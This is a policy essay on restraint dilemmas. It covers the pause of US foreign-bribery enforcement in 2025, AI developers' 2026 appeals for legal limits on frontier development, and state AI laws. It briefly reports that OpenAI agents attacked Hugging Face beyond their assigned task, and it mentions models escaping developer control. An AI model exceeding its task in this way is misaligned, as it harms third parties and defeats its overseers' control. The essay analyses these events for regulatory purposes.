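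The negotiations ended in 1997 with the Anti-Bribery Convention of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies. Each country that joins the convention must make it a crime to bribe foreign officials. In 1998 Congress made it easier to charge foreign companies under American law, even when the bribery had only a modest connection with the United States. If a foreign competitor of an American company paid bribes, the American government could now rely on the competitor's home government to act or prosecute the competitor itself. Direct prosecution works only for a state whose markets and banks foreign companies want to use.

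Customs officers could help enforce the phosphorus treaty, but a contract won with a bribe looks like any other contract, so each party to the bribery convention depends heavily on the other parties' prosecutors. OECD's *Working Group on Bribery* describes the group through which the parties review one another. Reviewers visit a country, hear from companies, academics and civil society, and publish a report with recommendations. The country under review cannot veto the findings. But if it fails to carry out its obligations, the group's measures, such as issuing a press release or sending a mission of officials, are much weaker than a fine.

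The process is also slow. In March 2025, the OECD Working Group on Bribery adopted a report on Belgium and invited the country to report back in March 2027, according to the group's *Public Summary Record* (2025). Belgium was then in the fourth round of reviews, more than 25 years after the convention took effect.

By the end of 2024, the parties had convicted or otherwise sanctioned at least 752 individuals and 315 companies for foreign bribery in criminal proceedings, according to the OECD's *5 key data insights* (2026). They had imposed another 201 sanctions through civil and administrative proceedings. Sixteen of the 46 parties had reported no sanctions of any kind. The number of individuals sanctioned fell from roughly 30 a year between 1999 and 2021 to around 22 a year between 2022 and 2024.

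These figures don't show how much bribery the convention prevented. A country with few multinational companies may have had little to prosecute, and a country counts as an enforcer even if it has punished only one person in a quarter of a century. Still, the 315 companies amount to about twelve a year across all the parties, which together account for most of the world's exports. A company based in one of the 16 countries has had little to fear from its own government, and China and India have not joined the convention. American companies therefore had better protection than in 1977 against rivals that paid bribes, but it was far from complete.

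### The pause of 2025

On 10 February 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to start no new FCPA investigations or enforcement actions for 180 days, unless she made an individual exception. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Pausing Foreign Corrupt Practices Act Enforcement* (2025), also directed her to review existing cases and write new guidelines. Once the guidelines were issued, every FCPA case would need her specific authorization.

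Trump reasoned that national security depends partly on American companies gaining "strategic business advantages" in critical minerals, deep-water ports and other infrastructure. He argued that prosecuting them for "routine business practices" abroad made them less competitive and the country therefore less secure. He complained that prosecutors had stretched the law too far, but he did not openly defend bribery, something Gutterman thinks companies had found very difficult to do in the 1980s.

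This argument would have been stronger before the convention. Hines's evidence concerns a ban that the United States adopted alone, but by 2025 most of its large competitors had the same ban, at least in law. The order cites no evidence of lost business and does not mention the convention. Trump could fairly have pointed to the countries that never enforce the convention or never joined it. But a general pause was a poor remedy, because it also stopped new cases against foreign companies that used bribes to beat American ones. Transparency International similarly warned that the pause would help unscrupulous businesses around the world that had feared American prosecutors.

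The Justice Department ended the pause on 9 June 2025, two months early, by issuing new guidelines, which Paul, Weiss' *DOJ FCPA Guidelines End the Enforcement Pause* describes. Prosecutors were to focus on bribery that involved drug cartels and other international criminal groups, harmed identifiable American companies, threatened national security or amounted to serious misconduct. They were also to limit "undue burdens" on American companies abroad, a phrase that ArentFox Schiff's *DOJ Issues New Guidelines for FCPA Investigation and Enforcement* quotes from the guidelines.

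Congress passed the Act to restrain American companies, but these priorities also made it a way to protect them. The department denied that it would choose targets by nationality. Winston & Strawn's *DOJ's June 9, 2025 FCPA Guidelines* nevertheless predicts more scrutiny of foreign competitors, partly because the guidelines attribute the most blatant bribery to foreign companies. If that prediction is right, other governments may see American enforcement as trade policy and become less willing to help with it.

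Two former chairs of the OECD's working group, Drago Kos and Mark Pieth, joined others in writing to the attorney general to object to the pause, the International Bar Association reported in *US presidency*. They did not write on behalf of the OECD. On 20 March 2025 prosecutors from Britain, France and Switzerland founded a joint taskforce, promising in the *International Anti-Corruption Prosecutorial Taskforce* statement to work together more closely. An official who signed the statement said the taskforce was "in no way a reaction to" the American pause. Mondaq's *US Halt on Foreign Anti-Corruption Enforcement Prompts New European Taskforce* casts doubt on this, given the timing and the absence of the United States.

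Other parties did not follow the American example in the next year and a half. Mondaq's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights: Summer 2026* reports that by the summer of 2026, Britain's Serious Fraud Office had made its first deferred prosecution agreement in several years, which lets a company avoid trial if it meets certain conditions, and the European Union had adopted an anti-corruption directive. Australian and Brazilian authorities resolved long-running foreign bribery investigations that autumn. If governments always relaxed their rules when a large competitor did, some should have begun to. But it may be too early to tell, since these cases and laws take years to prepare.

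### Enforcement in late 2026

American enforcement resumed, but on a smaller scale. According to Mondaq's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights: Winter 2026*, the Justice Department settled FCPA cases with two companies and indicted a third in 2025, while the Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces the Act through civil cases, brought none. The commission had still brought none by the summer of 2026. The Justice Department also tried to drop some prominent prosecutions it had begun before Trump returned to office.

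In March 2026 the Justice Department declined to prosecute Balt, a French medical device company that had reported its own bribery of a doctor at a state-owned hospital. Balt had to give up $1.2 million in illegal gains. Such a settlement doesn't deter bribery by itself, because a company loses nothing by trying if the worst outcome is having to return its gains. The department hopes leniency will bring more cases to light, and it may still prosecute the individuals responsible. In this case it indicted a former Balt executive and a former consultant.

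McBride notes in *The State Of FCPA Enforcement* that the Justice Department's page of corporate cases, last updated in July, listed only one action dated 2026. It concerned a company called Scoular, whose customs brokers paid more than $400,000 in bribes between 2013 and 2019 to Mexican officials, who then overlooked problems with its shipments across the border. This saved Scoular more than $6.5 million in fees and costs, and it agreed to pay over $10 million in criminal penalties. After subtracting the bribes, the company gained about $6.1 million, so a $10 million penalty would deter a firm that cared only about money if the chance of detection was above 61%. The department stressed that some of the bribes had benefited people associated with a cartel, although Scoular's staff had not known this.

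Prosecutors continued to pursue individuals. On 30 October 2026 the department announced a guilty plea from Jald Jensen, a former sales manager at an aircraft maintenance company that had settled its own case in 2012 (Morrison Foerster, *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026*, 2026). On 16 November it announced its first case under the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act, a newer law against foreign officials who demand or accept bribes (WilmerHale, *DOJ Announces First Enforcement of the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act*, 2026). McBride expects few corporate cases unless they fit the department's priorities. Nephew's *A Year Later* (2026) argues that the pause, staffing cuts and reversed sanctions have weakened American enforcement and leadership against corruption.

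### How the decision came open again

The ban had been in force for about 47 years when the president paused its enforcement, and Congress has not repealed it. He could do this without Congress because his administration controlled the federal prosecutors who enforced the ban. Companies were still legally bound by it during the pause, but they could reasonably expect that the federal government would not open new cases against them.

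A company that dismantled its anti-bribery controls in 2025 risked prosecution for any bribes that followed, even if the current government did not pursue them. Compliance Chief 360's *Anti-Bribery and Anti-Corruption Enforcement post-FCPA Pause* points out that another administration could prosecute violations within a five-year limit. A bribe paid in March 2025 would therefore generally remain open to prosecution until March 2030, more than a year after the next president takes office. California's attorney general also announced that he intended to prosecute bribery under state law.

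Competition did not force the pause, which was Trump's own decision. Earlier presidents had kept the law while many foreign companies could bribe legally, even though the competitive disadvantage was probably larger before the convention than in 2025. Trump could also have issued narrower guidelines without first stopping new cases, and the country could have sustained that.

One explanation is that companies tolerated the early law because the government seldom enforced it. Enforcement grew rapidly after 2000, and Rose-Ackerman and Hunt (2012) already described a backlash from parts of the business community. Companies have less reason to oppose a rule they can mostly ignore than one that costs them hundreds of millions of dollars. The Act's long survival is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a strictly enforced ban on some AI activity would last, especially as opponents of such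 a ban could make the same argument about competitiveness.

A government can also repair a lapse in bribery enforcement more easily than many lapses in AI regulation. Prosecutors can examine a company's old accounts and punish a bribe years later. If a company built an AI system during a similar lapse and lost control of it, prosecuting the company later would not restore control.

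## AI companies asking to be bound in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American frontier developers, asked for common limits on what their own companies build. Their reasoning resembles that of the Staffordshire pottery owners, who wanted to protect the children in their works but could not get every employer to agree. Both AI companies had already restrained themselves a little, so their voluntary limits can be compared with those they want the law to impose on everyone.

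### From a dropped pledge to an appeal to Congress

In February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dropped an unconditional pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company would make that change if it expected restraint to hurt it whenever rivals were close.

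In July, AI employees signed a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used nearly the same words on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He warned of a commercial race to the bottom and wrote that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* gives his two reasons for slowing down. AI models had begun to help build their successors, and OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks beyond their assigned task, in an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. Amodei thought an extra year or two before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the danger.

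He proposed that companies let in independent evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments seek coordination with authoritarian ones. He conceded that some useful forms of coordination between companies were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Antitrust law is the likely obstacle, because an agreement among competitors to slow development looks much like an agreement to restrict supply.

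*AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed within hours. Later that month OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. On 29 September the leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement to police themselves. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

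Two statements followed on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law for frontier developers and described what Anthropic was already doing voluntarily. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, which could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improved. They also wanted companies to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

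Altman and Brockman suggested basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about what comes next as if it had ten equally likely options. OpenAI published its own scores over time, although it considered them commercially sensitive.

The OpenAI statement describes a restraint dilemma almost exactly. OpenAI calls shared standards essential so that progress does not put more cautious companies at a disadvantage, and complains that it has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. But the statement doesn't ask for a binding rule. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that it relies on standards agreed between companies and gives government no specific role. OpenAI had already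 suggested in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that developers might collectively agree to limit how much AI capability grows each year.

VandeHei and Allen noted that Congress had passed no new law in the eleven weeks between Amodei's two essays. His proposal also had no bill or sponsor yet, according to *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), an article on a German investors' site.

### The five principles

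Amodei's law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess the risks each time they started to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and they would have to disclose serious incidents. Rules that apply only when a model goes on sale come too late for some dangers. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face while the company was still testing them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports the requirement but doubts that anyone can specify a report that an unwilling company could not game.

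The next principle is mandatory testing and auditing by government agencies or outsiders they license. According to Diario TI, the tests would cover biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. The government could block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, agrees that the government should have this power. But he expects its judgments to be contested under any procedure, because the science of assessing these risks is immature.

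Third, every frontier developer would have to give independent evaluators roughly the access of an employee, on the model of bank supervision. The evaluators would check whether the company's safety practices were adequate and whether it followed them. In October Anthropic accepted independent assessment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Mowshowitz writes that the companies have not fully kept their promise of employee-like access, since they also have trade secrets to protect. For example, when METR reported on Anthropic in November, Anthropic withheld much of the evidence for commercial reasons, according to Diario TI, which cites TechCrunch.

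The fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors with less and less human involvement. Amodei describes a range that starts with routine tasks AI companies have given models for years, such as writing code to filter training data. At the other extreme, a model would build its successor, which would build the next, without any human intervention or understanding. He thinks AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon. Anthropic is already somewhere between the two. METR found that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, a Reuters report.

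This process could accelerate. Suppose, for illustration, that each new model halves the time needed to build the next, so that successive generations take 8 months, 4 months, 2 months, 1 month and so on. All future generations would then fit within 16 months. Amodei proposes a waiting period, comparing it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. During the wait, a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future ones, but it could continue safety research. The wait would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen it. If all capability research stopped during a 60-day wait, each generation would take at least about two months.

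Amodei's fifth principle, "pacing the frontier", would let the government stop the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety and security. An agency would set the levels, and Amodei proposes no figures. He prefers this to limiting companies' computing power, while Lifland would rather limit the computing power that goes into AI research. Counting hardware is probably easier than measuring danger, but limiting hardware also restricts harmless research.

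According to passages Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei also wants federal law to let states go further in most areas, and wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they comply with the new law.

### Fourteen days alone, sixty by law

Anthropic has adopted a shorter version of the waiting period on its own. It has also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company will use the time to protect the model's weights (its trained parameters) from theft and to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend).

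| | What Anthropic does alone | What Amodei wants the law to do |
|---|---|---|
| Wait before a new model may help improve its successors | 14 days, as an experiment | 60 to 90 days at first |
| Models that must wait | Each model that advances the frontier | Frontier models with significantly greater capabilities |
| Next pretraining run | At least six weeks late, from November to January | An agency could block training |
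| General release of new frontier models | On hold until Anthropic detects misuse better | An agency could block release |
| Who may end the restraint | Anthropic | The law or an agency |

The legal wait of 60 to 90 days would be four to six times as long as Anthropic's own 14 days. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimated that the longer wait, applied at every step, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. The group estimated that the six-week delay to pretraining would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research would continue in the meantime, although Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low.

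Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, obtained similar results for superintelligence, estimating that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their results are hardly independent confirmation. But their explanation is convincing: while the newest AI model is held back, researchers carry on with the previous one, which is only slightly worse. If these estimates are roughly right, even the legal minimum would provide about a third of the shorter period Amodei hoped for in September.

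Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, more or less treats the gap between 14 and 60 days as a measure of the competitive penalty. In his reading, Amodei would like the longer wait but will not impose it on Anthropic without guarantees that OpenAI and other competitors will do the same.

A company with constant preferences could choose both numbers. Suppose it loses 10.5 from each week of waiting if rivals carry on, but only 3.5 if they wait too. It gains 12 from studying the new model in the first week, 11 in the second, 10 in the third, and so on. Alone, it waits two weeks, because it would lose more than it gained in the third. If everyone waits, it will accept nine weeks, or 63 days. The figures are invented to produce this result, but they show that a company can sincerely ask for a rule much stricter than its own practice,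 as the hockey players did with helmets.

There are other explanations. Anthropic calls its wait an experiment and may lengthen it, and it makes sense to try an unfamiliar restriction on a small scale. Its wait also applies to any model that advances the frontier, which may happen often, while the law's applies only to models that advance it significantly. Even a company that cared only about safety might wait longer under a law than voluntarily, because waiting does less good if rivals carry on.

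A less flattering possibility is that Anthropic gives up nothing by proposing 60 days. It already waits 14 days, but it will wait 60 only if Congress acts. Amodei could make this explanation less plausible by publicly promising to wait 60 days as soon as named rivals do. The gap between 14 and 60 days is therefore consistent with a competitive penalty but does not show how large the penalty is.

### How much ground restraint costs

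Amodei's main evidence that restraint sets a company back is that the American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company leads by three months, a six-week delay uses up half of its lead and a 90-day wait all of it. Anthropic's pace has also doubled, so a six-week delay now loses about as much progress as a twelve-week delay used to. Amodei has an interest in making Anthropic's sacrifice look large, but OpenAI also says that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost".

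Competitors did not wait for Anthropic. Constantin notes that, the day before Amodei's second essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the essay, counts four frontier models in the Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November. It also says that Anthropic released two new models on 9 November. These releases cannot show that anyone gained from Anthropic's delay, because the companies had trained the models earlier. The disadvantage of starting a run in January instead of November will appear only when its results reach customers.

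However, these companies control their own schedules and have repeatedly chosen to slow down. OpenAI interrupted the training of its best models, and Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that the company paused a quarter of its production engineering projects to free engineers for security work. Anthropic delayed both training and releases. In the strict version of the dilemma, neither company would have restrained itself at all without a rule.

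A short pause may benefit a company enough to make up for the ground it loses. Anthropic says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and a company whose model weights are stolen loses its lead anyway. Amodei also argues that safe practices attract talented staff and that other companies copy the practices when they lose recruits over them, which he calls a race to the top. If these benefits were large enough, companies would not need a law. But the benefits probably diminish as a pause gets longer, while the company keeps losing ground. The dilemma may therefore be real for a pause of many months but largely absent for one of two weeks.

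The rise in Anthropic's share price on 30 November proves little about whether investors punish restraint. The shares were up about 8% in early trading and 15.86% by the close, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). But this was a single day's movement, and the company had been on the stock market for less than two weeks. In that time its shares had traded between $73.85 and $115.10, and they had also gained on the previous trading day, before the essay appeared.

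Other news could also have moved the price. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), from the same German site, mentions the shares' inclusion in global MSCI indices that day, rumours of high revenue in November and a forthcoming announcement about encryption. According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic's October prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. If so, part of the news was old. Even if the essay did cause the rise, investors may have welcomed the prospect of a law that slows Anthropic's competitors. That would support the companies' critics more than the view that restraint costs a company nothing.

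### Why a signature is weaker than a statute

In the opening two-firm example, a state deters racing by making the expected fine larger than the gain of 1 that a firm gets from racing. The White House accord imposes no fine. Its external auditors may make it easier to discover that a company has broken its word, but the expected fine is zero even if discovery is certain. Embarrassment could drive away customers or staff, though perhaps not enough to outweigh a lead in the most valuable technology the company sells.

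The accord can still help if companies are in an assurance game, where each would restrain itself if it trusted the others to do so. OpenAI complains that it does not know what standards other companies follow, and honest auditors could address this lack of trust. But an agreement that depends on trust fails if one important company prefers to race while the others hold back. According to Diario TI, Amodei makes this point about self-regulation in general, arguing that a single company that does not comply could endanger the public. VandeHei and Allen quote his conclusion that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law".

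A law that lets an agency block training or release can deter racing without a fine. If the agency stops a racing firm before it gains anything, the firm ends up where restraint would have left it, minus the money it wasted on training. Suppose racing gains the firm 1 if the agency misses it. If a blocked firm loses 1, racing stops being worthwhile once the chance of a block exceeds one half. If it loses 3, a chance above one quarter is enough. The firm has already spent the training money, so the state does not have to collect a fine from a company that may be unable to pay.

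Blocking can also prevent harm that no later penalty would undo, such as a model's escape from its developer's control. But an agency can block a training run only if it knows about the run in time, so the rest of Amodei's proposal depends heavily on the embedded evaluators, and withheld evidence would weaken it. The waiting period is particularly hard to enforce without the evaluators, because an inspector would have to tell whether a researcher is using a new model to make its successor safer or more capable.

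The agency would also have to judge danger correctly. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody yet knows how to reliably determine a model's future dangers (cited in Common Dreams, 2026). They fear that companies would continue dangerous work with official approval. Their objection applies mainly to approvals of individual models. A fixed waiting period requires less judgment, since it applies even if the agency finds nothing wrong.

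### Whose interests the rules would serve

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of advisers on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. He argued that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but said the plan does not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would take half the revenue of a start-up with annual sales of $100 million. It would be a small expense for Anthropic, whose revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone was about $17 billion, according to *Anthropic Aktie Prognose*.

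Amodei answers that the law would exempt smaller companies. If Congress defines the frontier narrowly, this largely meets the objection for businesses that adapt existing models. It does less for a start-up that wants to compete with Anthropic, because the start-up would face the costs just as it became a serious rival. The exemption also has a drawback. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially those that users can download and modify.

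In a related objection reported by Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argued that companies with large legal teams would write the rules aimed at them and shut out newcomers. He also complained that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but doesn't discuss aligning the officials who would have the power to stop it. A defined administrative process partly answers this concern, as would court review of the officials' decisions. But as Kant wrote, the master needs a master too, so no process can remove the risk completely.

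Vice President JD Vance called the companies' appeals a "Trojan horse". Whether that is fair depends on what their lobbyists ask for, and Anthropic's record gives the charge some support. Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the think tank LawAI, praised the essay but said that Anthropic had supported exactly one federal bill. According to Common Dreams, this was an industry draft from October that would have displaced some state AI laws and let the government block dangerous models only when they posed imminent catastrophic harm. It would therefore have denied the government much of the blocking power that Amodei requested a month later.

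Amodei has promised that a law based on the five principles will be one of his top priorities. Bullock predicts that Anthropic will keep opposing strong legislation. Bullock's proposal that somebody draft the bill the essay describes and ask the company to support it would be a good test.

A rule can be good even if the companies asking for it have selfish motives. The pottery owners probably expected to benefit when Parliament bound their competitors, and the children benefited too. A legislature can accept the companies' evidence that they are in a dilemma and still decide for itself how strict the rule should be, who must obey it and which agency enforces it. The greater danger is that Congress adopts a draft written by the companies because nobody else has the expertise to write one.

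### Calls to stop altogether

Häggström objects that Amodei asks for too little and does too little alone. Even if recursive self-improvement took six more generations to get out of hand, and all progress stopped during each 14-day wait, Anthropic would delay the outcome by only 84 days. He believes that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whether or not others do. According to Freedom Bunker, Sacks reached a similar conclusion from the opposite side of the debate, arguing that Amodei should not run Anthropic if he sincerely thinks the most advanced AI might wipe people out.

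Amodei has to reply that Anthropic's departure would make things worse, or at least no better. In his second essay he says that he founded the company to reduce the overall risk by setting an example, and that it would stop if it ever came to believe that safe AI was impossible. How much the example reduces risk depends on how much other companies copy Anthropic. And Anthropic would be the one to decide whether safe AI was impossible, though it has strong reasons not to reach that conclusion, which is an argument for an outside authority.

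Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want Congress to go much further. In September they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations are in place. Casar answered Amodei's second essay by writing that "blog posts are nice" but laws are better.

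Amodei considers a stop infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI offers great benefits and that companies can build it safely. Only the first reason concerns competition, and that competition is between states. Inside the United States, a ban would remove the penalty for restraint just as his own law would, because it would bind every American developer. He therefore disagrees with Sanders and Casar mostly about how dangerous AI is and what the country would give up by stopping.

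A temporary pause would also be easier to check than a waiting period, much as British factory inspectors could check fixed working hours more easily than movable ones. Under a pause, a large training run would be evidence of a breach, whatever the company said it was for. The permanent ban would be harder to apply, because someone would have to decide when a model had surpassed human abilities, preferably before a company finished building it.

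## State AI laws and federal preemption in the United States

At the start of December 2026, Congress had passed no law on the safety of frontier models, so the American statutes written for frontier developers were state laws. Like a nation, a state that regulates alone may lose jobs and tax revenue to its neighbors, because companies that dislike its rules can move. Unlike nations, states have a government above them that can bind every company in the country. But Congress can also block state rules through preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, without replacing them with rules of its own.

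### Duties to disclose and duties to restrain

California first tried to restrain developers directly. SB 1047, which its legislature passed in August 2024, covered models that cost over $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut such a model down and to undergo a yearly outside audit. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties.

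Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialized ones might be just as dangerous. He thought California acting alone might be warranted if Congress did nothing.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which keeps the computing threshold but mostly requires disclosure. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it deploys a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. SB 53 does not require an outside audit.

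New York made a similar change within a single bill, the RAISE Act. The version its legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, after lawmakers agreed to amendments that dropped this prohibition and brought the text close to California's. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, written for a federal bill that would displace all three laws, describes them as closely related.

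| | SB 1047 (California, vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, as amended) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | Never | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Heaviest duties fall on | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | Frontier developers with annual revenue over $500 million | Frontier developers with annual revenue over $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
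| Highest fine | 10% of the cost of the training computation, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Duty not to release a dangerous model | Yes | Only if the developer's own framework contains one | Only if the developer's own framework contains one |

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act lets an official stop a training run or a release. SB 53 can restrain large developers indirectly, because it requires them to comply with the frameworks they publish. If a company writes that it will not deploy a model above some level of risk, California's attorney general can sue it for doing so. The company can avoid this by changing the framework first, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Such a law therefore makes a company's promise legally binding only until the company withdraws it. SB 53 was already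 in force when Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause, and did not prevent the change.

The fines are small compared with Anthropic's revenue, which works out at about $1 million every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. But a duty to disclose needs less deterrence than a duty to show restraint, because publishing a framework is a small burden and anyone can check whether it is on the company's website. In the two-firm example's terms, the gain from a breach is close to zero and the chance of detection is close to one. A $1 million fine would do almost nothing to stop a company from releasing a model worth billions.

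### Delaware and California

William Cary (1974) described in *Federalism and Corporate Law* how competition between states can weaken the law. Delaware earns much of its revenue from companies that incorporate there, and managers choose where to incorporate. Cary argued that Delaware had therefore relaxed its rules to please managers, and that other states had followed to avoid losing companies. He proposed federal minimum standards as a remedy.

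Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that investors pay less for shares in a company whose managers are free to exploit them, so states might compete to write better law. That argument is weaker for AI safety, because shareholders in a Delaware company can protect themselves by paying less for its shares, but someone harmed by an AI system may never have dealt with its developer.

One state's strict rules can also lead other states to tighten theirs, which David Vogel called the California effect in *Trading Up* (1995). California set stricter limits on car emissions than the rest of the country, and carmakers met them because they sold too many cars there to give up the market. Other states could then adopt the stricter standard cheaply.

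Which of the two outcomes occurs depends on what a company must do to escape the rule. A company can become a Delaware corporation just by filing paperwork, and Delaware law then governs relations between its managers and shareholders wherever it does business. The RAISE Act applies to models that companies develop, deploy or operate in New York, so a developer that moves its headquarters to Texas remains covered unless it also gives up its New York customers.

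Suppose a developer earns 100 units of revenue nationally, including 12 from California and 1 from Utah, and complying with a state's rule costs it 4. It will comply in California but would rather leave Utah than spend 4 to keep 1. If Utah copies California's rule, however, the 4 already spent covers both states, and the developer stays in Utah. Small states can therefore regulate more easily by copying a large state's rule than by writing their own. Utah's proposal used the same compute threshold as California's law, 10²⁶ operations, and nearly the same revenue threshold.

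In August 2024 OpenAI wrote to Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener answered that it applied to anyone doing business in the state. Elon Musk announced that summer that he was moving the headquarters of SpaceX and X to Texas, but he cited a California law on gender identity in schools, and he endorsed SB 1047 a few weeks later. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports a different warning from December 2026. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, said that some services, particularly those run by smaller businesses, might withdraw from states where compliance became too difficult.

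OpenAI and Anthropic kept their headquarters in San Francisco after SB 53 took effect. This is weak evidence against a race to the bottom, because the law requires so little that leaving over it would make no sense. Nobody knows what they would have done if SB 1047 had become law. A rule on how to train a model would present a starker choice, because a developer normally trains one model for the whole market and would have to either follow the rule everywhere or withdraw from the state.

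Disclosure laws, by contrast, lead to one national practice almost automatically, because people in Ohio can read a framework that a company publishes online for California. Lawmakers have converged too. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the main federal proposal, defines catastrophic risk using the same figures as SB 53: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This looks like the California effect working on legislatures instead of manufacturers. But convergence can also weaken a law, as when New York gave up its ban on dangerous releases in moving its text toward California's.

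### Pressure from Washington

Federal politicians first tried to remove the states' authority over AI without putting anything in its place. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Opponents of the moratorium included state lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* reported that by March 2026 supporters of preemption had twice failed to attach it to unrelated legislation.

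In November 2025, President Trump demanded "one Federal Standard" in place of 50 state regimes, as quoted in Jung (2026), *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*. He then turned to his own powers and signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11. According to the order, a patchwork of state laws makes compliance harder, especially for start-ups, and state laws can regulate conduct beyond the state's borders. The order also objects that some laws push ideological bias into models, citing Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination as an example. Trump also wanted American companies to win the international AI race without cumbersome regulation.

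The order told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the Commerce Department found "onerous". Neither measure repeals a state law, and Alan Butler, director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argued that the president has no authority to repeal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement under which some state laws would be preempted if they conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the commission cannot preempt state law either.

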